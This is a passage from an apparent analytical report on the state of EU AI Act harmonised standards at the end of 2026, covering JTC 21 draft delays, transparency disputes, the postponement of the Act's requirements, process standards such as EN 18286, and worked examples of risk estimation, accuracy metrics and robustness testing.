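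As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission write its own technical rules, known as common specifications, if the standards organisations refuse a request, miss its deadline, or deliver a standard that does not meet the request or does too little to address fundamental rights. The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a suitable standard, with none likely within a reasonable period. Common specifications create the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but they are somewhat less voluntary because a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

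CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline in the request, so the Commission has had an argument for using this power since September 2025. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to do so, because it valued the consensus behind standards and preferred to support JTC 21. It said it would reconsider if it judged a finished standard inadequate, and that it might issue guidance to fill gaps. Such guidance would help providers understand what the Commission expects, but would not give them a presumption of conformity.

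The lack of standards also affects who assesses biometric systems. Under Article 43, a provider may assess its own system if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. If these do not exist, or the provider has not applied them in full, a notified body must do the assessment. Emotion recognition systems are included in this category. Under the standards available at the end of 2026, a provider would therefore need a notified body to place software like that in Autischer and colleagues' exercise on the market as a high-risk system.

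For the Act's other listed uses, including employment, education and credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself whether or not it follows a standard. No outside assessor therefore looks at the recruitment tool before its release, and if standards are missing, the vendor interprets "appropriate" alone. A market surveillance authority might disagree later, but by then employers may have used the tool on thousands of applicants.

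### The ten areas at the end of 2026

The table shows the position in early December 2026. The project numbers come from Portail Qualité's list of July 2026, and "prEN" marks a draft. Where the last column gives July 2026, the stage after that date is unknown.

| Area in the request | Main project | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public enquiry opened in May 2026 |
| Governance and quality of datasets | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | Under development, July 2026 |
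| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Public enquiry opened in May 2026 |
| Transparency and information for users | prEN 18229-2 | Under development, July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Under development, July 2026 |
| Accuracy | New separate project | German records date the project to August 2026 |
| Robustness | New separate project | German records date the project to August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public enquiry opened in May 2026 |
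| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Adopted in July 2026, cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Under development, July 2026 |

JTC 21 has reorganised its work, so the same number can refer to different standards in different documents. The bibliography of EN 18286 gives 18229-2 as the standard on accuracy and robustness, while the older Luxembourg list gives it as the one on transparency. A provider that planned its compliance work around the older list could be waiting for the wrong standard.

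The newest projects cover accuracy and robustness, the areas where assessors most need a definition and a test method. The drafts on computer vision and language processing are further along, but neither is the general accuracy standard that the Commission requested.

### Why the drafts are late

CEN and CENELEC told the European Commission in September 2024 that work under the 2023 request was significantly behind schedule. The Commission set a new deadline of 31 August 2025 in response, but did not adopt the current, revised request until 23 June 2025. It gave the two organisations two months from notification to update their work programme, so the updated programme could arrive about a week before the standards were due.

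The Commission's explanation in the request is that the subject matter is "technically complex and novel". The order in which the standards have advanced supports this. JTC 21 finished the quality management standard first. Companies have used standards of this kind for decades, and ISO/IEC 42001 already existed, although it did not fit the Act. Work on accuracy and robustness, whose definitions researchers dispute, is among the furthest behind.

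Reaching consensus also takes time. In June 2025 JTC 21 put two drafts to an internal ballot, and both attracted "a substantial number of comments", according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*, which experts then had to work through in comment resolution meetings. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which represents workers' interests in the process, had convened its own task force to prepare comments. EU law calls for this broad participation, but it makes each round longer.

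In February 2025 about a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and the JRC also reviewed every draft for the Act against the checklist. They commented on problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards related to each other. Drafters had to rework texts that had already taken years, but a later refusal to cite the finished standards would have caused a longer delay.

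Resources are harder to assess, because nobody has published a count of the hours experts work. The work on AI covers several interlocking drafts at once, and the experts are unpaid. In a presentation to CEN and CENELEC's technical officers in January 2026, ETUC (2026) complained that "only 'professional' standardizers can afford to participate". The Commission lists the length of the process and the cost of taking part among the main difficulties for groups such as ETUC. Long delays may therefore reduce participation further, since the groups with the least money are likely to drop out first.

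### The shortcut of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met in mid-October 2025 and adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to make the main standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Under the plan described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, JTC 21 would set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The ordinary working groups would receive the results "for information and final comments". Each draft would then go to public enquiry as usual, but if the national bodies approved it at that stage, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote.

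The case for the measures is that the Act's requirements were due to apply in August 2026 and providers had almost nothing to follow. A small group can resolve contradictions in a text faster than a large one, and the enquiry still gives every national body a chance to reject the draft. CEN-CENELEC also said they had consulted the publicly funded interest groups and that the measures were temporary. In late 2025 the Commission was still pressing for the "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

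The main objection to skipping the formal vote is that CEN and CENELEC then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, which JTC 21 begins preparing after publication. This requires a weaker form of consensus than the ordinary procedure. A national body that supports the draft on risk management but has found an error in one clause can vote for a text it knows to be faulty or against one it mostly supports. If the draft passes, the faulty clause goes to the Commission for review and may gain legal effect before it is corrected.

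The choice of drafters is also contentious. Experts who were "already active" in October 2025 were largely those whose employers could spare them for years of committee work. A small group drawn from them could understand the drafts well but have a narrow view of which risks are acceptable. The working groups kept a right to comment, but this gives them less influence than writing the text would.

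It is doubtful how well the measures have worked. EN 18286, the first standard to appear, did not take the shortcut to its end. Its iTeh Standards catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026. Three more drafts reached public enquiry in May, which is progress. But with a few weeks of the last quarter left, nine of the ten areas still had no cited standard.

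### Who takes part and who can read the texts

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to disclose whom the experts work for, make consultants name their clients, and publish minutes and working documents. The Commission replied that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. That figure comes from a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025.

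Both statements can be true, because "independents" may include consultants with industrial clients, and a headcount does not show who writes the text or attends every meeting. Outsiders cannot easily check either claim, because the committee's online platform lists the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. The Commission also argued that companies rightly have a central role, because the work requires technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards.

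EU law gives a formal role in standardisation to four publicly funded organisations, which represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, so it has more influence than an observer would. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental organisation ECOS mostly monitors the work without taking an active part. The workers' organisation ETUC leads the inclusiveness group and receives on average about €366,000 a year from the EU for its standards work in all fields.

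None of the four has a vote, and ETUC said it does not have the 34 experts it would need to influence every national member of CEN and CENELEC. It can issue a formal opinion on a draft, but said this right has "limited teeth". A trade union that wants a limit on error rates in recruitment software must therefore persuade national committees one at a time, whereas a multinational company can place its staff on several of them.

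Access to the finished texts has improved since the Court of Justice's judgment of 5 March 2024 in case C-588/21 P. The Commission had refused requests from two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, for copies of harmonised standards. The Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing them. The Commission acknowledged in its 2025 standardisation request that the AI standards may be subject to such access requests.

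The Commission reads the judgment narrowly. It told the Ombudsman that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal publishes its reference. By that reasoning, people have had a strong claim to see EN 18286 since 14 October 2026, but no such claim to the nine sets of drafts. The Commission argued that it had to refuse access to preparatory documents because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which treat working documents as confidential and whose members sell the finished standards. It added that anyone can see and comment on a draft during the public enquiry.

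The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied. In her letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she wrote that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Corporate Europe Observatory had proposed rules like those for the Commission's expert groups. The Commission objected that these groups exclude people with conflicts of interest, so the same rule would shut AI providers out of JTC 21. That is a fair objection to adopting all the expert-group rules, but a weaker one to publishing the names of the experts' employers, because that would not exclude anyone.

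Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account, reviews the substance of the standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. But she suggested that it use its existing means to encourage more transparent procedures. Her office announced the outcome two days later in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The suggestions do not bind CEN or CENELEC, which are private organisations with their own rules.

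Closed records also make vague clauses harder for assessors to interpret. The minutes might show whether a clause is vague because the drafters disagreed about a number, decided that no single number could fit every system, or ran out of time. An assessor who knew the reason could interpret the clause accordingly. Without the records, assessors in different countries have to guess, and may guess differently.

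### How the law gave way

The Act's requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. As the standards fell behind schedule, companies saw that they might have to comply without them. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, publicly asked the EU for a two-year pause.

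In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the requirements until it had confirmed that standards or other support tools were available. Providers would then have had six months to comply for the listed uses and twelve months for regulated products. The proposal also set final dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, in case the confirmation came late or never came.

This design would have given providers at least six months to prepare after the tools were ready, unless the final date arrived first. But nobody could have known the starting date until the Commission announced it, which would have made it hard to plan a product or a budget. The timetable would also have depended partly on a committee in which some of the companies subject to the Act help to write the standards. Those companies could have slowed the work without acting in bad faith, because a company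 with little to gain from an early finish has little reason to send more experts.

Parliament and the Council removed the condition and kept the final dates. The law firm Arthur Cox dates the agreement in principle to 7 May 2026. The resulting law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the old date. It delayed the requirements for the listed uses by sixteen months and those for regulated products by twelve. Under the Commission's version, the requirements could have applied sooner if the standards had arrived early.

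The legislators gave late standards as a reason for the postponement. According to the recitals, "the delayed preparation of standards" had made compliance more burdensome than expected, as had delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. Supporters could add that, without the postponement, providers would have paid consultants to interpret the law and then paid again once the standards appeared.

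In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about what the postponement would mean for the people the requirements protect, and asked the legislators to keep the delay as short as possible. The postponement will also have effects after the new dates because, except for systems that public authorities use, the Act generally applies to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the starting date. Vendors that release recruitment tools before December 2027 may therefore avoid the requirements for as long as they don't significantly change the design.

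A different criticism is that postponement rewards poor preparation. *Making digital regulation work*, an analysis on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that governments revising the EU's digital laws should also concentrate on implementing the existing ones properly. The Commission could have used the months before August 2026 to prepare common specifications, the fallback in Article 41, at least for logging or transparency, where a workable minimum seems easier to agree on. But it would have had to write technical rules without the experts' consensus, and JTC 21 might have lost volunteers once their work looked redundant. The fallback may therefore be more useful for pressing JTC 21 to finish than for replacing its standards.

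The standards may still not be ready by the fixed dates. EN 18286 took roughly a year from the start of its public enquiry to its citation. At the same pace, the drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging would gain legal effect around May 2027, about seven months before the requirements apply to the listed uses. The accuracy and robustness standards would have to enter public enquiry around the end of 2026 to gain legal effect by December 2027, and their projects were only a few months old. The shortcut could save some time, but a critical review by the Commission could cause delays.

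The Commission's request also expires on 28 February 2027, before any of these estimated dates. The Commission has already replaced the request once to allow for delay and would probably have to extend or replace it again. If accuracy and robustness standards are still missing on 2 December 2027, the vendor of the recruitment tool will have to justify its metric and pass mark without them, and a provider of facial recognition software will need a notified body that can judge its metric and pass mark.

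## Standards for how the provider works

EN 18286, the only harmonised standard with legal effect under the AI Act at the end of 2026, describes how a provider should organise its work. The draft standard prEN 18228 does the same for risk management. An assessor can use such standards to check whether the provider has a procedure, whether its staff follow it and whether they keep records that prove it.

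Suppose an auditor is checking the vendor of the recruitment tool. The vendor's procedure requires a manager to approve an acceptance threshold before each test, and the current test plan sets it at a recall of 75 per cent. The auditor picks one release, asks for the plan, the test report and the release log, and compares dates and version numbers. She might find that the vendor set the threshold after seeing a result of 80 per cent, or that it tested version 3.1 and sold version 3.2. She can find either of these serious faults without any opinion about recruitment. But if the dates and versions are in order, the procedure gives her no grounds for objecting that 75 per cent is too low.

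A second auditor with the same documents would probably report the same faults, so this part of an assessment can be quite consistent. Auditors are more likely to disagree where a standard uses words such as "appropriate" or "effective", because they must then judge how good a procedure is as well as whether it exists.

### What EN 18286 requires

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), the draft that went to public enquiry, sets out the requirements for providers in detail. The published version has different clause numbers and a revised Annex ZA. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) divide the standard into two layers in *EN 18286*, a webinar by BSI, which is both the British standards body and a certification company. The first layer covers the organisation's management responsibility, planning, staff competence and regular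 reviews. The second covers each AI system from its design to the end of its use.

The standard also defines quality unusually, as fulfilling regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. In general quality management, quality includes meeting customers' expectations. Under the standard's definition, a recruitment tool that breaks the Act is of poor quality even if employers are very happy with it.

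| Area | What the provider has to do | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Design control | Turn the law into system requirements that are complete, unambiguous and verifiable, and approve them before release | What those requirements are, such as how accurate the system must be |
| Verification and validation | Write test plans that fix the test conditions and the limits for accepting a result | The metric, the test data, the limits and how often to validate |
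| Data | Run documented procedures for every step from collection and labelling to retention and disposal | How good the data must be, unless another standard settles it |
| Monitoring after sale | Gather information from users, logs and complaints until nobody uses the system any more | The indicators, and how large a deviation is tolerable |
| Documentation | Keep a technical file for each system and a common description of the quality system, written for auditors | How to present the evidence |

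The requirements on testing come closest to what an assessor of accuracy needs. A test plan must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting results, and the test must be reproducible. As under Article 9, the vendor of the recruitment tool has to set the limit before the test but decides what that limit is.

Validation restricts this choice somewhat, because it must show that the specification is adequate for the intended purpose. Verification shows only that the system meets the specification. The recruitment tool would pass verification with a recall of 80 per cent against a minimum of 75. It might still fail validation if employers interview everyone it selects and the vendor never considered precision. An auditor can ask for the vendor's record of why the specification is adequate, and report a fault if there is none.

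The provider must review planned and unintended changes to a system and link each version on the market to its own documentation. If the system keeps learning after sale, the provider can describe the expected changes in advance, with test methods and limits for each. The quality system also covers bought-in components, so a vendor that builds its tool on another company's language model has to decide how to check that model. The draft requires providers to report serious incidents within two days if they affect critical infrastructure, ten days if they involve a death, and fifteen days otherwise.

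Other passages are only recommendations. According to the draft, it is "essential to consult workers" and their representatives when developing a system for recruitment, but this sentence is an example attached to a clause that providers "should consider" consultation. Standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for advice, so an auditor could not fail the vendor for not consulting anyone.

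Annex ZA of the enquiry draft links the standard to all thirteen elements that Article 17 lists for a quality management system, from the compliance strategy to the division of responsibilities. The annex makes the element on risk management conditional on a risk management system that complies with Article 9. It does not cover the second paragraph of Article 17, under which providers may scale their quality management system to their size but must keep the necessary rigour.

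The draft's coverage of Article 11 is much narrower, extending only to the first sentence, which requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. A later sentence, which the draft does not cover, requires the documentation to include the minimum contents listed in Annex IV of the Act. Under the draft, following the standard would therefore create a presumption that the provider maintains the documentation, but not that it contains everything an assessor needs. Because CEN and CENELEC revised the standard's annex before publication, a provider has to check these limits against the final text.

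### A hazard in a hospital triage system

EN 18286 requires a risk management system for each AI system and cites prEN 18228 as a way to build one. The original proposal for prEN 18228, which BSI published, was to compare Article 9 with existing standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 and write the missing text. The resulting draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), follows product safety tradition, in which risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The draft may still change, since the German public enquiry closed only on 11 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

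The Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. Suppose a provider sells software that ranks patients in an emergency department by urgency, and nurses can override the ranking. The department sees 50,000 patients a year. About 100 of them are having a heart attack without the usual chest pain, and the software is poor at recognising these cases.

The draft requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the levels, so the provider has to set them before analysing any hazard. This provider decides that the software may contribute to death or lasting injury in no more than one patient in 100,000.

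The provider next identifies hazards, based on the system's intended purpose, foreseeable misuse and characteristics, and works out how each could lead to harm. Here the hazard is the software's weakness with unusual symptoms. In one scenario, a woman arrives on a busy night with nausea and back pain, the software ranks her as non-urgent, and the nurse accepts the ranking. The hazardous situation is that she waits for hours without treatment, and the harm is permanent heart damage or death. If such symptoms are more common among women, the same weakness may also be discriminatory, and the draft has a separate annex on setting criteria for fundamental rights.

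In risk estimation, the provider quantifies each step in this chain. It estimates that the software gives a low rank to 20 of the 100 patients, that nurses catch half of these errors, and that one in five of the remaining patients suffers serious harm. That makes two patients a year, or one in 25,000, which is four times the limit. The provider therefore has to conclude in the evaluation step that the risk is unacceptable.

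Testing shows whether the estimate was realistic. The provider writes a test plan, assembles 500 past cases from several hospitals and finds that the software gives 100 of them a low rank, which matches the estimate of 20 per cent. The draft also has a clause on testing in real-world conditions, which matters here because old records cannot show how nurses react to a ranking.

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to control the risk first by changing the design, then by adding safeguards against risks that the design cannot remove, and then by informing and training users. The provider retrains the model on more unusual cases, blocks a low rank for certain combinations of symptoms until the patient has had a heart trace, and adds a warning to the instructions. When it repeats the test, the software now gives a low rank to 20 of the 500 cases, or 4 per cent.

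| | Before risk control | After risk control | After a year in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a wrongly low rank, per year | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Errors that nurses miss | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Patients seriously harmed | 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Risk per patient | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 125,000 | About 1 in 83,000 |

The remaining risk, called residual risk, is now within the limit. But the provider also has to evaluate the overall residual risk, which combines this hazard with all the others. The extra heart traces, for example, may keep other patients waiting longer.

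The last column shows why the process continues after sale. Nurses have come to trust the software and now catch only a quarter of its errors, so the risk is above the limit again even though the software has not changed. To notice this, the provider would need a faster signal than the number of injured patients, such as how often nurses override the ranking, because at the predicted rate one department would have an injury only about every two and a half years. The provider would then have to act, perhaps by redesigning the screen or requiring a second look at some patients.

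The provider records all of this in a risk management file, where an assessor can trace the hazard from its first description to the latest monitoring report. The assessor can see that the provider set the criterion before making the estimate and tested each control. The estimates are harder to check. If the provider had assumed at the start that nurses catch nine errors in ten, the original software would have appeared to harm 0.4 patients a year and met the limit without any improvement. A hazard that nobody thought of would not appear in the file. The draft's annex of example hazards makes such omissions less likely, but it cannot cover every product.

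### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

Many companies started organising their AI work before the European standards existed. The two best-known general documents are ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023.

| | EN 18286 | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Providers of AI systems, mainly high-risk ones | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Any organisation that designs, develops or uses AI |
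| What it covers | A defined set of AI systems and the organisation behind them | The organisation's management of AI | The organisation's handling of AI risks |
| Certification | Possible, but does not replace the Act's conformity assessment | Possible | NIST offers none |
| Presumption of conformity with the AI Act | Yes, for the requirements it covers | No | No |

The NIST framework is voluntary guidance that groups its recommendations under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "map", an organisation works out the context and possible effects of a system, and under "measure" it selects metrics and documents the risks it cannot or will not measure. An assessor could learn a lot from those records. But NIST wrote desired outcomes rather than auditable requirements, so two companies can both truthfully say they follow the framework after doing very different amounts of work.

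American lawmakers have nevertheless given the framework some legal weight. Texas's 2025 AI law protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's version of the framework for generative AI or a similar recognised framework. This protection helps a carefully run company after it has broken the law, whereas the European presumption helps a provider show that it met a requirement.

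ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, and an outside body can certify that an organisation meets them, but the certificate does not show that a particular system complies with the AI Act. A vendor could obtain one for its whole AI business, release a recruitment tool a few months later and show customers the same certificate, although no auditor had looked at the tool.

The content also differs. Organisations that apply ISO/IEC 42001 select controls from a list based on their own risk assessment. A harmonised standard may not leave that choice to the provider, as Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the enquiry draft. Naderi and colleagues compare ISO/IEC 42001 with the Act and find that the standard has no equivalent to the Act's requirements for a compliance strategy, the reporting of serious incidents or communication with authorities. They also find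 that it covers data management only through selectable controls, and that it requires evaluation of the organisation's performance, whereas the Act requires monitoring of each system.

A company with the certificate can build on the work it has already done. Naderi and colleagues see a large overlap in documentation, management responsibility, planning and internal reviews, though they call this their own assessment, and BSI sells services for both standards. The remaining work mostly concerns the evidence about each product. Modulos, which sells AI governance software, similarly describes the Act's quality system as pointing "outward toward each AI system".

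### Can a good process produce a bad system?

Critics of process standards argue that a provider can follow every procedure and still sell a bad product. In the triage example, a competing provider might set its limit at one seriously harmed patient in 20,000. The original software, at one in 25,000, would have met that limit, so the competitor could have released it unchanged. Both providers would have complete files, although the competitor's software would harm five times as many patients.

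The definition of quality in EN 18286 adds to the problem. If quality means meeting the legal requirements, and the law requires "appropriate" accuracy, the provider has to define what is appropriate before anyone can audit the system. The auditor then compares the system with the provider's own interpretation. Naderi and colleagues recognise an extreme form of this difficulty in systems that are not high-risk. Most of the Act's requirements do not apply to these systems, and the researchers warn that certified quality then "collapses toward an empty statement". By their count, about 47 per cent of the standard would be fully assessable for these systems, 37 per cent would need reinterpretation, and 16 per cent would lose its content.

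Defenders reply that only process evidence carries over from one system to another and from one year to the next. A test result applies to one version of a system and one group of people. When the vendor retrains the recruitment tool, the old figure may no longer be accurate, but a procedure that requires a new test before every release still applies. The same auditor can use similar questions for recruitment software and hospital triage, which have no metric in common. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, makes a related case for management systems in *ISO/IEC 42001 and EU AI Act*, which describes the Act as the rulebook and ISO/IEC 42001 as making compliance "repeatable and auditable".

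The reply is right about retraining, but "only" is too strong. The laboratory test for lead applies to every toy within its scope, and a provider that repeats the same accuracy test on each release gathers product evidence over many years. Process evidence also goes out of date, because staff leave and a procedure designed for two releases a year may not work when a company updates its model every week.

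Process evidence is more valuable when combined with test results. An assessor who sees only a recall of 80 per cent cannot tell whether the vendor ran one test or ran twenty and reported the best. The test plan, logs and version history can show which happened. Procedures without results are just as incomplete, because they show that the vendor looks for errors but not how many remain in the product.

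Under the Act's procedure for assessment by a notified body, the body examines both the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it has to carry out adequate tests itself. When the provider does its own assessment, good records help mainly if a market surveillance authority asks for them later.

How much the criticism matters in practice also depends on how closely assessors question providers. An auditor who accepts any signed document would pass both triage providers, while one who knows emergency medicine could ask for the evidence that nurses catch half of the errors, or for the reasoning behind a limit of one in 20,000. The draft risk standard has an annex on objective evidence for such criteria. Such questions make a process audit more useful, but they also reintroduce professional judgement, on which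 two auditors can differ.

There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 on what certification has changed, and much of it comes from organisations with an interest in the answer. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says that the standard "changes everything", which is premature because the requirements it supports do not apply yet. So far, the standard offers a clearer route to showing compliance with Article 17. The webinar and ISACA's article explain how certified management systems could make compliance easier, but neither reports whether certified companies' AI systems make fewer errors.

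In the webinar, BSI also describes its separate performance testing of AI models as complementary to ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which implies that the certificate does not provide information about a model's performance. On the same slide, BSI states that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party conformity assessment. This is wrong for most of the uses listed in the Act, and might lead a company to buy an assessment it does not need.

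A convincing study would measure error rates or incidents before and after certification and compare them with those of similar uncertified companies. Comparing the two groups at a single point in time would not be enough, because companies that seek certification may already be better run.

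## Standards for measuring and testing a system

A separate group of standards describes how to measure a system's performance, such as how many suitable applicants a recruitment tool misses. An employer cannot learn this from a quality management certificate. Most of these measurement standards were still drafts in early December 2026. They provide the most guidance for systems with a limited set of possible outputs, such as "select" or "reject", and the least for chatbots.

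The table lists the main documents. The dates come mostly from the catalogue pages of ISO/IEC, the German standards body DIN (2026) and iTeh Standards.

| Standard | Property | Method and output | Status | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 4213 | Performance in classification and related tasks | Formulas for metrics such as recall, applied to test data | Technical specification from 2022; wider revision in draft | Published edition covers classification only |
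| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Robustness of neural networks | Formal methods, which give a proof, a counterexample or no result | Published in 2023 | Result may be inconclusive |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Robustness of neural networks | Statistical tests, which give a failure rate or a drop in performance | Draft; voting closed in April 2026 | No values for thresholds |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality in general | A model that names and arranges quality characteristics | First published in 2023 | Gives the assessor names, not results |
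| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Whatever the risks make important | Selection of software-testing techniques according to risk | Published in November 2025 | Different testers may choose different tests |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Accuracy in language processing | Automated metrics and human ratings for each task | Draft; German enquiry closed on 4 November 2026 | No separate entry for open conversation |
| prEN 18281 | Accuracy in computer vision | 39 entries on metrics, with rules for each task | Draft; enquiry opened in March 2026 | Results hold for one moment and one set of conditions |
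| prEN 18283 | Bias in data and systems | Measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias | Draft edition dated November 2026 | Depends partly on what the provider specifies as unwanted |
| prEN 18284 | Quality of datasets | Metrics for properties such as representativeness | In preparation in August 2026 | Measures the data, not the system |

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists ISO/IEC 4213, ISO/IEC 23282 and prEN 18281 as supporting standards for the main European drafts. The separate draft on accuracy, prEN 18229-4, is not specific to any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. It will therefore probably have to refer to other documents for task-specific metrics.

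### Metrics for particular tasks

Classification, in which a system puts each input into a category, is the easiest task to measure. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 4213 (ISO/IEC, 2022) describes how to measure a classifier's performance. The recruitment tool is a classifier because it selects or rejects each applicant. Two laboratories that apply the standard to the same 10,000 decisions and the same list of suitable applicants should both get a recall of 80 per cent and a precision of 47 per cent. The revision, which ISO/IEC registered as a draft on 29 May 2026, adds regression (predicting a number), clustering (grouping similar items) and recommendation, so a job platform that recommends vacancies would need the new edition.

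Testing computer vision takes more steps, because a laboratory must first decide what counts as a correct output. Suppose a camera system draws a box around each pedestrian it detects. The laboratory compares each box with one that a person drew, and divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. This ratio is the intersection over union. If the boxes are the same size but one is shifted sideways by 30 per cent of its width, the ratio is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. The laboratory then needs a threshold above which the two boxes count as a match.

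In a hypothetical test with 100 pedestrians, a system draws a close-fitting box around 60 of them (overlap above 0.75) and a looser box around another 30 (overlap between 0.5 and 0.75), and misses ten. The draft standard prEN 18281 defines detection accuracy as matches divided by the sum of matches, missed objects and false detections. With a matching threshold of 0.5, all 90 boxes count as matches, so the system scores 90/(90 + 10), or 90 per cent. With a threshold of 0.75, each of the 30 looser boxes counts as a false detection and its pedestrian as a miss, so the score is 60/(60 + 40 + 30), or 46 per cent. The draft text on the iTeh Standards site describes 0.5 as typical.

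The drafters deal with such choices largely by requiring laboratories to disclose them. For example, anyone who reports calibration error must state the number of bins used to calculate it. The laboratory sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. For the improved emotion recognition model in Autischer and colleagues' exercise, the calibration error is at least 10.5 percentage points with any number of bins, assuming that the model's confidence and accuracy figures are averages over the same images. The error could be larger if the laboratory split the bins further, because overconfidence on some images can offset underconfidence on others in the same bin.

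Disclosure lets a reader see why two results differ, but it does not make them comparable. The draft states that its metrics are "point-in-time measurements under defined test conditions" and do not guarantee stable performance elsewhere. The draft is also unfinished, and one passage still says that a tracking metric combines "X key types of errors", with no number in place of the X.

Language systems are even harder to test, because a good answer can take many forms. According to the contents list from DIN (2026), the draft of ISO/IEC 23282 covers dozens of tasks, including translation, summarisation, speech recognition, emotion recognition and writing source code. It includes metrics that count shared words or word sequences, metrics that another trained model calculates, and protocols for human raters.

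The drafters needed more than word counts because a wrong summary can score higher than a correct one. Suppose the correct summary of a medical note is "The patient may leave hospital today". A system that writes "The patient may not leave hospital today" scores 100 per cent on the simplest measure of word overlap, because it has reproduced all six words of the correct summary. A system that writes "He can go home this afternoon" scores zero. A human rater would notice that the first summary is wrong, but human ratings cost more and raters disagree. A language model can rate summaries more cheaply, but the laboratory then relies on the same kind of system it is testing.

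The draft's chapter on questions and dialogue has entries for answering questions and for generating multimedia content from prompts, but none for conversations of several turns, in which a user might correct a misunderstanding or change the subject. A laboratory could use the draft's methods to test single answers from a bank's chatbot, but it would have to design the rest of the assessment itself.

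### Local robustness: a worked example

Robustness has the most exact test method of the properties in Article 15, at least in one narrow sense. A system is locally robust around an input if its output stays the same for every other input within a given distance, ε. In symbols, a classifier *f* is locally robust around an input *x* if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ within distance ε of *x*.

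Take a classifier with two numerical inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂. It multiplies them by the weights *w* = (2, −1), adds *b* = −0.5, and accepts an application if the resulting score is positive. For the input *x* = (1, 0.5), the score is

2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0

and the classifier accepts. An assessor wants to know how much the inputs could change, perhaps through rounding or a measurement error, before the decision changed.

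Suppose each input may change by up to ε in either direction. The score falls most when the first input decreases by ε, which lowers it by 2ε, and the second increases by ε, which lowers it by another ε. The lowest possible score is therefore 1.0 − 3ε, which is positive as long as ε is below 1/3, or about 0.33.

When ε is 0.3, this calculation proves that none of the infinitely many permitted changes can reverse the decision. When ε is 0.4, it produces a counterexample. The input (0.6, 0.9) has a score of 1.2 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the classifier rejects it.

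The result depends on how the assessor measures distance. The calculation above limits the change in each input separately. An assessor who used straight-line distance would get a limit of 1.0/√5, or about 0.45, and would pass the classifier at 0.4. The mathematics also does not determine the right ε, which depends on how large the errors are in real applications.

The result also applies only near one input. For the input (0.5, 0.4), the score is 0.1, and changing each value by just over 0.03 can reverse the decision. A laboratory therefore has to repeat the calculation for many inputs. Even then, the results don't show whether the decisions are correct, because a classifier that accepts everybody is perfectly robust.

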